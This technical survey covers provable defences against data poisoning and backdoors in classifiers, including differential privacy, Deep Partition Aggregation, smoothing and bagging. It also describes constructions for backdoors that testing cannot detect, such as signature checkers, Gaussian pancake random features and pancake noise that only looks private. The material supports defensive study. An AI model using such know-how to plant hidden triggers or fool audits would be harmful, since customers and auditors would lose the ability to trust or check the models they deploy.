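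For δ = 0, Ma and colleagues prove that

$$J(\tilde D)\ \ge\ e^{-k\varepsilon}J(D)\ \ \text{if } C\ge 0,\qquad J(\tilde D)\ \ge\ e^{k\varepsilon}J(D)\ \ \text{if } C\le 0$$

where D is the clean training set and D̃ the poisoned one. The proof writes the average cost as a sum over thresholds. For a cost that is never negative, the average equals the integral over all a ≥ 0 of the probability that the cost exceeds a. "The cost exceeds a" describes a set of models, so differential privacy limits how far each of these probabilities can move, and the same factor carries over to the integral.

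The same attack can often be described as minimizing either a positive or a negative quantity, and the two bounds then give different limits. Suppose the attacker minimizes the share of patched images that the model does not classify as a "7", which averages 99% after clean training. With ε = 0.1 and k = 10, the first bound keeps this share above 36%, so the attack success rate could be as high as 64%. Equivalently, the attacker minimizes the negative of the attack success rate, which averages −1% after clean training. The second bound keeps this above −2.7%, so the attack success rate is at most 2.7%. Both bounds hold, so the defender can use the tighter one. With 50 poisoned examples, the first bound allows an attack success rate of 99.3%, and the second gives no information because its limit exceeds 100%.

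The result also implies that an attacker must change at least (1/ε) ln τ examples to divide the average of a non-negative cost by τ. At ε = 0.1, cutting the average cost to a tenth means changing at least 24 examples. With δ = 0, no finite number of changed examples can bring the average cost to zero unless it was already zero.

DP-SGD has a positive δ, and there the guarantee is weaker. If the cost lies between 0 and a maximum $\bar C$, the bound becomes

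$$J(\tilde D)\ \ge\ \max\Big\{e^{-k\varepsilon}\Big(J(D)+\frac{\bar C\delta}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}\Big)-\frac{\bar C\delta}{e^{\varepsilon}-1},\ 0\Big\}$$

In the example above, with δ = 0.00001, the bound reaches zero at 93 poisoned examples, and from that point on the theorem no longer rules out a perfect attack.

Ma and colleagues also built attacks on two older kinds of private training. One adds a random term to the loss before minimising it, and the other adds noise to the finished weights. The attacks worked once they could change enough examples, but they did less damage than the theorem allows. Ma and colleagues suggest that differential privacy may protect better than the theory predicts. Better attacks might close part of the gap between the observed damage and the theorem's limit.

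Xie and colleagues (2023) studied a similar property in federated learning, where many participants train a shared model without pooling their data. Rose and Oprea discuss this work alongside the bound of Ma and colleagues. If differential privacy covers everything that one participant contributes, k is the number of malicious participants, and each of them may hold any number of poisoned examples.

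### Why the trigger needs its own limit

Group privacy compares two training sets and holds everything else fixed, including the test image. For a backdoor, it compares how a model trained on poisoned data and a model trained on clean data classify the same patched image. It does not show how the clean model classifies that image.

The 2.7% above holds only if cleanly trained networks rarely classify a patched 4 as a "7". This is plausible for a small patch in the corner, but an attacker can choose a trigger that already misleads ordinary networks, for example by optimizing the pattern as an adversarial perturbation. Suppose that 40% of cleanly trained networks classify the triggered 4 as a "7". With the same ε and k, the best limit that group privacy gives after poisoning is 78%, which offers little protection.

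A defender who knew the trigger could measure the clean rate, but the attacker chooses the trigger and keeps it secret, so a proof has to cover every trigger up to some size. For a fixed network, randomized smoothing of the test image provides such a proof, covering every trigger within the certified radius. A full certificate against backdoors has to account for both the change from the plain image to the triggered one and the change from the clean training set to the poisoned one.

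The defender usually doesn't have the clean training set, only one that may contain poison. A certificate computed from that set covers every training set within k changes of it. If the attacker made at most k changes, undoing them takes at most k changes too, so the certificate also covers the clean set. Similarly, a certificate around the test image as received covers the image without the trigger, if the trigger is small enough.

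### Deep Partition Aggregation

Levine and Feizi (2021) proposed Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA), a defence that needs no noise in training. DPA sorts the training examples into separate buckets by a fixed rule, such as a hash of each example, and trains one model on each bucket. The models then vote on every test input. Training has to be deterministic so that a bucket the attacker has not touched always yields the same model.

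Suppose that 100 models vote on an image, with 70 votes for "4", 20 for "7" and the other 10 spread over other digits. Each example that the attacker adds or removes affects only one bucket, so it changes at most one vote. In the worst case that vote moves from "4" to "7", which shrinks the lead by two. After 24 poisoned examples the count is at worst 46 to 44, and "4" still wins. A 25th could produce a tie at 45. The certificate for this image is therefore 24 examples, whatever they contain and however strongly they affect their own models.

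Replacing an example can do more damage than adding one. Rose and Oprea note that if a hash of the example determines its bucket, an altered example may land in a different bucket from the original. One replacement then changes two models, so the vote of 70 to 20 withstands only 12 replacements.

With 100 models, the certificate can cover at most 49 changed buckets, even if all the models agree. Using more buckets raises this limit but leaves less data for each model. On MNIST, each model trains on about 600 images with 100 buckets and about 300 images with 200 buckets.

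*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy*, by Saxena and colleagues (2026), fits DPA into the theory of differential privacy. Suppose the trainer picks one of N buckets at random and uses only the model from that bucket. If an attacker has changed R buckets, the trainer picks a changed one with probability R/N, and otherwise the result is unaffected. This procedure satisfies the definition of differential privacy for R changes with ε = 0 and δ = R/N. Such a δ would be far too large to protect anyone's privacy, but the guarantee works well for robustness because ε = 0 removes the exponential factor, so the damage grows only in proportion to R.

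### Joining the two halves

Saxena and colleagues use the privacy profile, the curve δ(ε) of the smallest δ for each ε, to join training and testing in one certificate. Let $p_1$ be a lower bound on the share of random runs that return the winning class, and $p_2$ an upper bound on the share for the runner-up. A run includes both the random training and the random noise on the test image. The answer is safe if

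$$\max_{\varepsilon}\,e^{-\varepsilon}\big(p_1-\delta(\varepsilon)\big)\;+\;\max_{\varepsilon}\,e^{-\varepsilon}\big(1-p_2-\delta(\varepsilon)\big)\;>\;1$$

The first term is the winner's lowest possible share of runs after the attack. The second is the lowest possible share of runs that avoid the runner-up. If the two add up to more than 1, the winner stays ahead. For DPA without test noise, the best choice is ε = 0, and the condition becomes $p_1-p_2>2R/N$. With 70 and 20 votes out of 100, this again allows R up to 24.

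If the defender also adds noise to the test image, and the noise alone has the profile $\delta_b(\varepsilon)$, the combined profile is

$$\delta(\varepsilon)=\frac{R}{N}+\Big(1-\frac{R}{N}\Big)\delta_b(\varepsilon)$$

With probability R/N the draw hits a changed bucket, and the proof treats that draw as lost. Otherwise only the change to the test image matters. The table shows the results for shares of 70% and 20% among 100 models, with Gaussian test noise of standard deviation 0.25 on pixels scaled from 0 to 1.

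| Buckets the attacker may change | Certified ℓ2 length of the trigger |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.171 |
| 10 | 0.114 |
| 20 | 0.043 |
| 24 | 0.009 |

The first row equals the radius from Cohen and colleagues' theorem, since without poisoning only the test image changes. Each poisoned bucket then reduces the margin. The radii are small compared with real triggers, since turning one black pixel white is a change of length 1. The noise would need a standard deviation of about 1.5 to cover that change with these vote shares, even without poisoning, and that is more than the whole range from black to white. A larger lead in the vote would increase the radii, but heavy noise tends to shrink the lead.

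### Certificates for DP-SGD

Bounding the effect of poisoned examples on DP-SGD requires a more careful analysis, because each example can enter many batches during training. The k changed examples share the same batches and noise, and most batches contain few or none of them, but the rule e^(kε) treats them as k separate worst cases.

In their experiments on CIFAR-10, Saxena and colleagues drew batches of 128 images on average from 50,000, so each image entered a given batch with probability q = 0.00256. If an attacker has added 100 images, a batch contains none of them 77% of the time, exactly one about 20% of the time, and two or more about 3% of the time. Clipping means that each one can move the sum of the gradients by at most the clipping norm C. Measured in units of C, a single step in the worst case compares these two distributions:

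$$\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2)\quad\text{and}\quad\sum_{j=0}^{R}\binom{R}{j}q^{j}(1-q)^{R-j}\,\mathcal N(j,\sigma^2)$$

The first is the noise on a clean batch, and the second is the same noise shifted by j, the number of poisoned images that happen to be in the batch.

A program then combines thousands of such steps. For each possible outcome, the privacy loss is the logarithm of the ratio between its probabilities under the two training sets. Losses from separate steps add up, so repeated convolution gives the distribution of the total. Saxena and colleagues use an existing Google library for this. Noise on the test image counts as one more step. If an attacker adds some examples and removes others, the program needs a separate calculation for each split between additions and removals, R + 1 in all, but this gives a tighter result than one calculation for the worst mixture.

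An earlier proof mishandled the case where several poisoned examples enter one batch. In *Enhancing the Antidote* (2023), Liu and colleagues extended the approach of Ma and colleagues from average cost to individual test inputs, with a better group-privacy analysis of DP-SGD. They correctly computed the chance that a batch contains at least one of r changed examples as $1-(1-q)^r$. But their proof relied on a result that assumes all r examples together move the gradient sum by at most one clipping norm. The clipping limit applies to each example separately, so r of them in one batch can move the sum r times as far.

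Saxena and colleagues derive a corrected version, which keeps the chance of hitting a batch but divides the noise level σ by r. With their σ of 3 and r = 100, the analysis must treat σ as 0.03. This is safe but pessimistic, because it treats a batch with any poisoned image as if it held all 100. Their own method uses the actual distribution of j, and in their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10 it certified more than the older accounting did.

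They also observe that at these settings each step behaves almost like plain Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ/q, which allows a rough estimate by hand. For CIFAR-10, σ/q is about 1,170. Eight passes over the data take 3,125 steps. The total shift over independent steps grows with the square root of their number, here about 56, so R poisoned examples shift the run by about 56R/1,170, or 0.048R standard deviations. If 90% of the models that this training produces agree on an image, the answer is safe up to a shift of 1.28 standard deviations, which is 26 added or removed examples. At 99% agreement the limit is 48 examples.

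The same run has an ε of about 0.15 at δ = 0.00001. With those values, the e^(kε) rule would certify only 10 examples at 90% agreement. The sharper count certifies 26, which more than doubles the guarantee but does not change its order of magnitude. A trigger whose length equals the standard deviation of the test noise reduces the guarantee from 26 examples to 16, assuming that 90% of runs still agree after the noise is added to the image.

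These guarantees cover slightly fewer changes than real attacks need. *Narcissus* poisoned 0.05% of a training set, which for CIFAR-10 would be 25 images. An altered image counts here as one removal and one addition, so 25 altered images make 50 changes. That is just over the limit for 99% agreement, even before allowing for the trigger.

The certificates weaken with longer training, because each additional pass gives the poisoned examples more chances to affect the model. Saxena and colleagues found this decline across runs of 8, 10, 12 and 15 passes.

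The trainer also has to estimate the share of models that agree, by repeating the entire private training many times with fresh randomness and counting the answers. Establishing 99% agreement on a single image with 99.9% confidence takes 688 models, even if they all give the same answer. Saxena and colleagues acknowledge that certification requires "many models" but do not say how many. They point out that the runs can be done in parallel and that the work happens before deployment.

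In their experiments, they started from a network that others had trained on ImageNet and applied DP-SGD only to the further training on MNIST or CIFAR-10. This greatly improves accuracy under heavy noise, but the certificate covers only the data used in the DP-SGD stage. The proof would not apply if someone had poisoned the ImageNet images or tampered with the downloaded weights.

### RAB and noise on the whole training set

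Another group of certificates works with any training algorithm and randomizes the data instead. *RAB*, by Weber and colleagues, is an early example aimed at backdoors. It adds Gaussian noise to every training image, trains a model on the noisy set, repeats this with fresh noise and combines the models' predictions by vote. It uses the mathematics of randomized smoothing, treating the entire training set as one very long image. An attack is certified not to change the prediction if its total ℓ2 length is within the certified radius.

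The total length of the change to the training set grows with the square root of the number of poisoned images. A white 3 by 3 patch has a length of 3 on one image and 30 across 100 images. With noise of standard deviation 1, certifying a radius of 30 would require agreement too close to perfect for sampling to confirm. Stronger noise would extend the radius but make the training images unreadable.

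Saxena and colleagues do not count *RAB* as a joint certificate because its definition of robustness does not cover simultaneous changes to the training data and the test image. This is the same distinction as between the two comparisons above. Rose and Oprea extend the bound to also cover a change to the test image so they can compare it with their own method.

### Random samples with noise

Rose and Oprea combine noise with bagging, in which each model trains on a small random sample of the data, drawn with replacement, so most poisoned examples never reach a given model. The defender adds noise to the test image and may also flip some labels at random. The attacker in their threat model can replace training examples but not add or delete them. Separate limits apply to how many examples the attacker can replace, how far each image can move in ℓp distance, whether its label can change, and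 how far the test image can move.

Sampling alone yields a certificate. If each model is trained on k examples drawn at random from n, of which m are poisoned, its sample contains at least one poisoned example with probability $1-(1-m/n)^k$. The poisoned examples cannot change the winning class if its lead in vote share is more than twice this probability. Like DPA, this certificate assumes that the attacker controls the vote of every model whose sample contains a poisoned example. For samples of 100 from a training set of 13,007 images, it can cover at most 89 poisoned images, even when all the models agree.

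Noise helps with the models that did draw some poison. Suppose a sample contains s poisoned images, each moved by at most a distance $r_{\text{train}}$, and the trigger moves the test image by at most $r_{\text{test}}$. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, the attack shifts this sample and the test image together by at most

$$\frac{\sqrt{s\,r_{\text{train}}^2+r_{\text{test}}^2}}{\sigma}$$

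standard deviations. The certificate averages over s, which follows a binomial distribution, and so it gives most weight to samples with few poisoned images.

Rose and Oprea measure how far apart the clean and attacked distributions are using f-divergences, each of which applies a convex function f to the ratio of two probabilities. The most useful here are the hockey-stick divergences. For a number β, the hockey-stick divergence is the largest value, over all events, of the event's probability in one distribution minus β times its probability in the other. (Rose and Oprea subtract a constant when β is below 1.) With β = e^ε this is the δ(ε) of a privacy profile, so the method reaches the same quantity as Saxena and colleagues without assuming that the training is private. The formulas for individual kinds of noise then combine automatically, whereas earlier work required a new proof for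 each combination.

Their clearest result is on MNIST-17, the 1s and 7s of MNIST, with 13,007 training images. The attacker leaves the labels correct but can change each poisoned image, and the test image, by an ℓ2 distance of up to 1, enough to turn one pixel from black to white. *RAB*'s certified accuracy was trivial once the attacker could poison more than 0.5% of the training images (about 65). The new method still had a certified accuracy of over 45% when the attacker could poison 2% (about 260).

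The difference comes from the number of poisoned images that enter the formula. A sample of 100 contains two on average, and their combined length with the trigger is √3, or about 1.7. *RAB* keeps all 260 poisoned images, which brings the combined length to about 16. At σ = 1, a vote share of 99.9% certifies a length of about 3.1, which is enough for eight poisoned images and the trigger.

The 45% does not show that anyone can build a good classifier with a certificate of this size, although the comparison with *RAB* still holds. The task has only two classes of similar size, so a classifier that answers "1" for every image would be right about half the time, and no poisoning or trigger could change its answer. That useless classifier's certified accuracy would be at least as high as that of a method that scores 45% at this level of poisoning.

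The certificate also depends heavily on how far each poisoned image may be changed. In a simpler test on MNIST, without a trigger or changed labels, noise extended the certificate substantially when poisoned images could change by a length of 1. At a length of 2, most of this gain was gone, and the result was close to that of a sampling-based certificate that allows unlimited changes to poisoned images. The white 3 by 3 patch has a length of 3, so almost all of the protection against images poisoned with it comes from leaving them out of most samples. The noise must still be strong enough to cover the trigger on the test image.

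It is harder to certify a model against attackers who also change labels. Random label noise improved on plain sampling only for the two-class tasks. Rose and Oprea explain that an image remains recognisable with noise on every pixel, but a training example has only one label, so flipping it destroys most of the example's useful information. On MNIST-17, heavy noise on images and labels extended the certified range to 3.5% of the training set, or about 455 images. That experiment left the test image unaltered, so the figure applies to poisoning without a trigger.

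The method needs 10,000 models for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10. Each model is small and trains on little data. For backdoors on MNIST, each uses 300 noisy images for 200 passes. Even so, the whole ensemble processes about 500 times as many images as one ordinary model that makes 20 passes over the full training set. The benefit is that the 99.9% confidence applies to all test images together instead of to each one separately. DPA needs much less computation because its 100 models together process each training image only once per pass, and the defender can reuse them for any number of certificates.

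Rose and Oprea list how to balance sampling and noise as an open problem. Smaller samples exclude more poison but give each model less to learn from. Stronger noise masks larger changes but also obscures the image. Their certificates, like the others here, depend only on the vote shares, not on the kind of model that produced them. Rose and Oprea suggest that facts about the learner or the dataset could yield stronger guarantees, but nobody has yet shown how much stronger.

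## Proofs about backdoors that testing cannot find

The certificates for poisoned data assume that the trainer honestly runs the stated procedure, but a customer who buys a finished model cannot be sure of this. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will find. As in *BadNets*, neither adversarial training nor differential privacy helps against such a trainer. An attacker who can only poison an honest trainer's data has much less control, and under some conditions no backdoor attack through the data can succeed.

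### The dishonest trainer

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a loan classifier. The bank checks the classifier's accuracy on applications it has kept back. The company secretly charges applicants to tell them how to change the last digits of the amount they request so that the classifier approves the loan. Ordinary applications almost never contain these digits, so the bank's accuracy check doesn't reveal the backdoor.

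Formally, the backdoor consists of two algorithms. The first trains a classifier and produces a secret key. The second takes an input and the key, and returns a nearby input on which the classifier gives the opposite answer. The trigger can therefore differ from one input to the next, unlike a fixed patch.

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the dishonest trainer's classifiers from honestly trained ones. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows at most polynomially with a security parameter, such as the length of the key. It may do slightly better than guessing, but its advantage must shrink faster than one over any polynomial in that parameter. Black-box undetectability covers testers who can only submit inputs and read the answers. White-box undetectability also covers testers who have the architecture, all the weights and the training data.

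### A backdoor locked with a digital signature

Goldwasser and colleagues introduce their black-box construction with a simple code. The trainer divides the input's coordinates into n groups and picks a secret string of n bits. In each group, the altered network checks whether the number of non-negative coordinates is odd or even and compares the result with that group's secret bit. If all n comparisons match, the network outputs the sign of one reserved coordinate instead of its normal answer. For n = 100, the chance that the secret string matches a given input is about 1 in 10³⁰. The attacker can make any input match by flipping at most one sign per group. However, anyone can find the secret string by reading the network or work it out from enough triggered inputs.

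Digital signatures keep the attacker's secret out of the network. A signature scheme has a private key for signing messages and a public key for checking signatures. Without the private key, nobody can feasibly forge a signature on a new message, even after seeing many valid ones. The trainer builds the public key and the checking procedure into the classifier h. If an input consists of its main content w, one bit y and a block s long enough for a signature, the backdoored classifier is

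$$\tilde h(w,y,s)=\begin{cases}(-1)^y & \text{if } s \text{ is a valid signature of } (w,y)\\ h(w,y,s) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

To use the backdoor, the attacker sets y to the desired answer, signs (w, y) and writes the signature into s.

The theorem applies to every training procedure. It assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Much of cryptography already depends on this assumption. The backdoor is black-box undetectable, and people who see triggered inputs still cannot make new ones. Even someone with the full description of the network cannot feasibly find a single input on which it differs from the original. They may, however, notice that the network contains a signature checker, so the construction is not white-box undetectable.

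### A backdoor hidden in the random numbers

The white-box theorems cover a much narrower class, networks with one hidden layer whose weights are random and stay fixed. In the main example, random Fourier features, the classifier is

$$h(x)=\operatorname{sign}\Big(\sum_{i} a_i\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i)\big)\Big)$$

An honest trainer draws each vector $g_i$ from a standard Gaussian distribution and each $b_i$ uniformly between 0 and 1, then learns only the weights $a_i$ from the data. The dishonest trainer picks a secret vector k and draws the $g_i$ so that $\langle g_i,k\rangle$ is always very close to a half-integer, such as 0.5, 1.5 or −2.5. Adding k to the input then shifts the angle inside every cosine by an odd multiple of π, which reverses the cosine's sign:

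$$\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i,x+k\rangle+b_i)\big)\approx-\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i)\big)$$

Every term in the sum changes sign, so the classifier's output flips. Because the half-integers are only approximate, the proof also assumes that the sum is never too close to zero on valid inputs.

Researchers call this distribution "Gaussian pancakes" because the points lie in thin parallel layers perpendicular to the secret direction and look Gaussian in every other direction. Distinguishing it from a true Gaussian is at least as hard as certain problems about short vectors in lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. An efficient test for the backdoor could therefore be used to solve these lattice problems, which cryptographers believe are hard even for quantum computers.

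The dishonest trainer uses the customer's data and runs the prescribed algorithm, changing only the source of random numbers. A cryptographic proof that the trainer ran the right program on the right data would therefore not rule out a backdoor.

For any constant c, the trainer can choose a key that changes only $d^{1/c}$ of the d coordinates and has length $2d^{1/(2c)}$. With a million coordinates and c = 3, the key changes 100 of them and has length 20. For comparison, geometry alone puts most random points within a distance on the order of √d, here 1,000, of some decision boundary. But hiding such a sparse key relies on a lattice problem being hard in only 100 dimensions. The theorem describes what happens as the dimension grows, so it does not show whether a problem of that size is hard in practice.

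This backdoor is also easy to copy, since anyone who sees an input before and after the backdoor is activated can subtract one from the other to get the key. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for a random layer of ReLU units, which relies on the assumption that finding a sparse pattern in noisy data is hard. They call the white-box result a proof of concept. It does not cover networks, such as ordinary image classifiers, in which gradient descent trains every layer.

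### Noise that only looks private

*GPM* (2025) applies the same distribution to differential privacy. A standard way to answer a numerical query q(D) about a dataset privately is to add Gaussian noise. The Gaussian pancake mechanism adds pancake noise instead:

$$M(D)=q(D)+\sqrt{2\pi}\,\sigma\cdot H_{k,\beta,\gamma}$$

Here k is the secret direction, γ sets how close together the layers are and β sets how thick they are. The factor √(2π) matches the scale to ordinary Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Without the key, no efficient test can tell the two kinds of noise apart.

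Someone with the key can measure the published answer along k. Suppose the layers are very thin and 1 apart, with one at zero, and the true answer measured along k is 3.2 for dataset D and 3.5 for D′. The noise may change this measurement by hundreds, but always by nearly a whole number. Its fractional part therefore stays near 0.2 for D and near 0.5 for D′, so one published answer is enough to tell the datasets apart. If S is the set of answers whose measurement along k has a fractional part near 0.2, the probability of S is close to 1 under D and close to 0 under D′, so the definition of differential privacy fails for any useful ε.

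An efficient audit without the key would not expose the substitution, because its results would be practically the same with either kind of noise. The ε of DP-SGD also assumes true Gaussian noise, so it depends on a trustworthy source of random numbers.

### Why testing cannot establish robustness

Suppose a training algorithm always produces perfectly robust classifiers. If an undetectable backdoor exists for this algorithm, a dishonest trainer can deliver a classifier that has an adversarial example near every input, and no efficient test can distinguish it from a robust one. For black-box tests, this is true of every training algorithm, because the signature construction works with all of them.

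Gradient-based attacks such as PGD do not help against the signature backdoor either, because they would have to find a valid signature. The adversarially trained digit network of Mądry and colleagues scored 89.3% against their strongest PGD attack. If someone had hidden a signature checker in it that read small differences in pixel brightness, its score would have been practically the same, but the key holder could have controlled its answer on any image.

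The white-box theorem also limits robustness certification. A sound certifier never certifies a radius within which an adversarial example exists, so it must refuse to certify a backdoored random-feature network at any radius at least as large as the key's length. If an efficient certifier often certified honest random-feature networks at such a radius, its decisions would distinguish them from backdoored ones, which the theorem rules out. Efficient sound certifiers must therefore almost always fail to certify honest random-feature networks at these radii, however robust the networks are. Goldwasser and colleagues describe this as a significant roadblock to certifying robustness.

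The roadblock applies only where white-box undetectability has been proved, and it has not been proved for networks trained to have tight interval bounds. Interval bounds cover every allowed change to an image, including one that writes a valid signature into it. If they certify an image, no trigger within the allowed changes can alter the network's answer, whoever trained the network. The customer has to compute the certificate from the delivered weights, since a certificate from the seller could be for a different network. If the bounds fail to certify an image, the customer still doesn't know whether the network has a backdoor, because the bounds often fail on networks without one too.

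### Changing the model instead of testing it

Randomized smoothing replaces the delivered model, so its guarantee doesn't require the customer to trust the original. For a model h with outputs between −1 and 1, let $\bar h(x)$ be the average of h over copies of x with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. Goldwasser and colleagues give the bound

$$|\bar h(x)-\bar h(x')|\ \le\ \frac{e\sqrt2}{\sigma}\,\|x-x'\|_2$$

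which holds for any h, even a malicious one. The constant e√2 is about 3.84. With σ = 1, a trigger of length 0.1 changes the output by at most 0.38, while a complete flip from −1 to 1 is a change of 2.

Smoothing can make the model less accurate. If inputs are uniform over some region of d dimensions and the true function changes by at most L per unit of distance, smoothing raises the average error by at most 2Lσ√d. For a digit image with 784 pixels and σ = 1, this is 56L, a weak guarantee unless L is very small. The customer can instead measure the smoothed model's accuracy on test data, without assuming a value for L. However, a trainer who knows σ can design the backdoor with a longer trigger and an error-correcting code so that the signature survives the noise.

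Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that a backdoored network can be built so that further training by gradient descent has no effect on it. Their construction runs three copies of a yes-or-no network side by side and takes a majority vote. Changing any single weight can alter at most one copy's answer, so it never alters the vote. Every derivative is therefore zero, whatever loss the customer uses, and the weights never move. Anyone who tried a single training step would find this suspicious. The proof doesn't cover adding random noise to all the weights at once. Signature backdoors tend to survive retraining even without the three copies, because the checker rejects every input the customer can produce and so may receive no gradient. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open how far backdoors in random features can survive gradient descent.

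Verified training would stop both constructions. The trainer proves cryptographically that it ran an agreed algorithm on agreed data, and the customer supplies the random numbers or generates them jointly with the trainer. Producing such a proof takes much more computation than the training itself. Verified training also doesn't help a customer who hires the trainer for its expertise, because then there may be no agreed algorithm to check.

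### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Smoothing fails against backdoors that do not rely on a small change to the input. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer et al., 2024) gives the example of a model that screens tax returns and has a secret list of people whose returns always pass. The trainer can make the model give the wrong answer for every input close to a listed person's return. All the noisy copies of that return then get the same wrong answer, so the smoothed model is stable but wrong.

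Their solution is to query the model far from the input in question, an idea from research in the 1980s on correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, the user draws a random number u, asks the program for x + u and y − u, and then asks it to add the two results. The program usually answers these queries correctly even if it is wrong about x + y. Repeating this with fresh random numbers and taking the majority answer makes an error very unlikely.

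The method for machine-learning models needs similar structure in the true labels. Suppose that the labels are nearly a linear function of n input variables and that the inputs are uniformly distributed over a convex region. To get a clean answer at a point x*, the defender draws two random points on a line through x*, reads the model's answers there and estimates the value at x* from the straight line through those answers. The defender repeats this and takes the median of the estimates. The sampling rule makes each point, taken alone, uniformly distributed over the region, so a model that is accurate on nearly all inputs is probably accurate at both points, wherever x* is.

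The defender needs no labelled examples, and the number of queries doesn't depend on n, whereas learning the function from scratch takes a number of examples proportional to n. But extending the line magnifies errors, by a factor of up to 20n in the theorem's bound. With n = 100, if the answers at most points are accurate to 0.001, the answer at x* is guaranteed to be accurate only to 2, and the trainer can still steer it within that margin. If the noise in the true labels is benign, a refined version uses some labelled examples to remove the systematic bias and slow the growth of the error.

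Goldwasser and colleagues also treat functions of n bits. Any such function is a weighted sum of parities, each of which records whether the number of −1s in a chosen group of bits is odd or even. They assume that every parity in the true function has a weight of at least τ in absolute value. If the suspect model is accurate enough, its weights differ from the true ones by at most τ/3. For yes-or-no labels, this requires an error rate of at most (τ/12)². With τ = 0.3, that is about 0.06%, and each parity in the true function then has a weight of at least 0.2 in the model, while all others have at most 0.1. The Goldreich–Levin algorithm finds the parities with large weights by querying the model. The defender then estimates their true weights from trusted labelled examples and discards the model.

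Goldwasser and colleagues point out that the security definition resembles differential privacy. It requires that the trainer's choice among accurate models have almost no influence on the defender's result.

The defender can check the model's accuracy on a few labelled examples but usually has to assume the structure of the true labels. Goldwasser and colleagues show that when the labels have no structure, queries to the suspect model help the defender no more than labelled examples do, so the defender may as well train a new model. These proofs do not apply to ordinary image classifiers, because photographs are not distributed uniformly over a convex region of possible images.

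### An honest trainer with poisoned data

*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) studies an honest trainer who receives poisoned data. There are two classes, and the trainer picks the classifier with the fewest training errors from a fixed family that includes the true one. The attacker mounts a dirty-label attack on one class, using a patch that doesn't change an example's true class. The attack counts as successful only if some classifier in the family fits all the clean and poisoned data, and the trained classifier gives the false label to nearly all patched test inputs of the attacked class.

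Manoj and Blum prove that a successful backdoor attack exists if what they call the memorization capacity of the family of classifiers is at least 1, and that none exists if it is 0. The capacity is the largest number of separate sets of inputs that ordinary data never contain for which the following holds: however the sets are labelled, some classifier in the family gives them those labels and still agrees with the true classifier on ordinary data with probability 1. For backdoors, only sets that an allowed patch can produce count.

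Suppose, for example, that a linear classifier is trained on images whose corner pixel is always dark. The weight on that pixel has no effect on clean images, so poisoned examples can make it large enough to decide the answer whenever the pixel is bright. If the data occupy only s of d dimensions, the spare capacity is at least d − s. With enough spare dimensions, even a random pattern works as a trigger, and the attacker doesn't need to know where the data lie. But if the data fill a convex region in all d dimensions, a linear classifier through the origin has no spare capacity, because any change to it alters its answers on some ordinary data.

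The number of poisoned examples that suffices depends on the desired success rate and on the family's VC dimension, the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. It does not depend on how much clean data the trainer has, so adding more clean data does not stop the attack. The impossibility result requires that some classifier fit the poisoned data perfectly, so it does not rule out partial attacks on a trainer who accepts some training errors.

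### Robust training and filtering

Manoj and Blum also prove that adversarial training can detect poisoned data. They assume that the trainer knows every patch the attacker might use and can find the classifier with the lowest robust loss. This loss is the share of training examples that some allowed patch causes the classifier to get wrong. To get a clean stop sign right, the classifier must answer "stop" with any allowed patch, but to get a poisoned one right, it must answer "speed limit" for a stop sign that has the attacker's patch. No classifier can do both, so enough poison keeps the robust loss high, as it did in their MNIST trial. Given enough data, the trainer either gets a classifier that resists all allowed patches or knows to reject the training set.

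In practice, PGD finds the worst change only approximately. The theorem also does not cover triggers outside the threat model, such as the bright corner patch when r = 0.3.

Under the same kind of assumptions, filtering out the poison and learning a robust classifier are nearly equivalent. Suppose that at most a third of the data is poisoned and that a filter keeps almost all the clean examples. If some classifier has low robust loss on the filtered data, adversarial training on that data gives a classifier that also resists patches on new data. Conversely, an algorithm that learns robustly when a share 2α of the data is poisoned can be used to build a filter for data with a poisoned share α, for α up to one sixth. Manoj and Blum attribute the factor of two to a limitation of their analysis.

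The equivalence is about how much data each task needs. It extends to computing time only when the trainer can minimize the robust loss efficiently, which is possible for linear classifiers with suitable sets of perturbations. Manoj and Blum leave open to what extent adversarial training detects backdoors in deep learning.

### Watermarks, defences and transferable attacks

*The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) proves, more generally, that every learning task has at least one of three things: a watermark, a defence against adversarial inputs, or a transferable attack. A watermark is behaviour that a model's owner plants to recognise the model later, much like a backdoor with a legitimate purpose. A transferable attack uses adversarial inputs that also fool models other than the one the attacker used to make them. The theorem does not identify which of the three a particular task has.

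A transferable attack can exist only for a computationally complex task, because anyone who has such an attack can use it to build a cryptographic primitive, a basic component of secure systems. For tasks with bounded VC dimension, *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* proves that a defence exists even against attackers with unlimited computing power, so these tasks have no transferable attack. This is compatible with the backdoors that Manoj and Blum found in linear classifiers, which also have bounded VC dimension, because those backdoors come from poisoned training data and the defence deals with adversarial inputs.

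## Measured costs of adversarial training

Manoj and Blum's method of detecting poisoned data works only if clean data would give a low robust loss, but the loss is high even on clean photographs. The best published networks for CIFAR-10 still misclassify about a quarter of the test images under attack, so a high robust loss is weak evidence of poisoning. Each adversarial training update also takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

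### How researchers measure robust accuracy

A weak attack, such as one with a badly chosen step size, makes a network look more robust than it is. Some early defences hid the network's gradients, which made gradient-based attacks fail even though adversarial examples still existed. *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) recounts that adaptive attacks, which are tailored to a particular defence, easily got around these defences.

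AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published in 2020, combines four attacks and has no parameters for the tester to choose. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically. The third searches for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary, and the fourth tries random square-shaped changes using only the network's outputs. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if none of the four attacks makes the network misclassify it.

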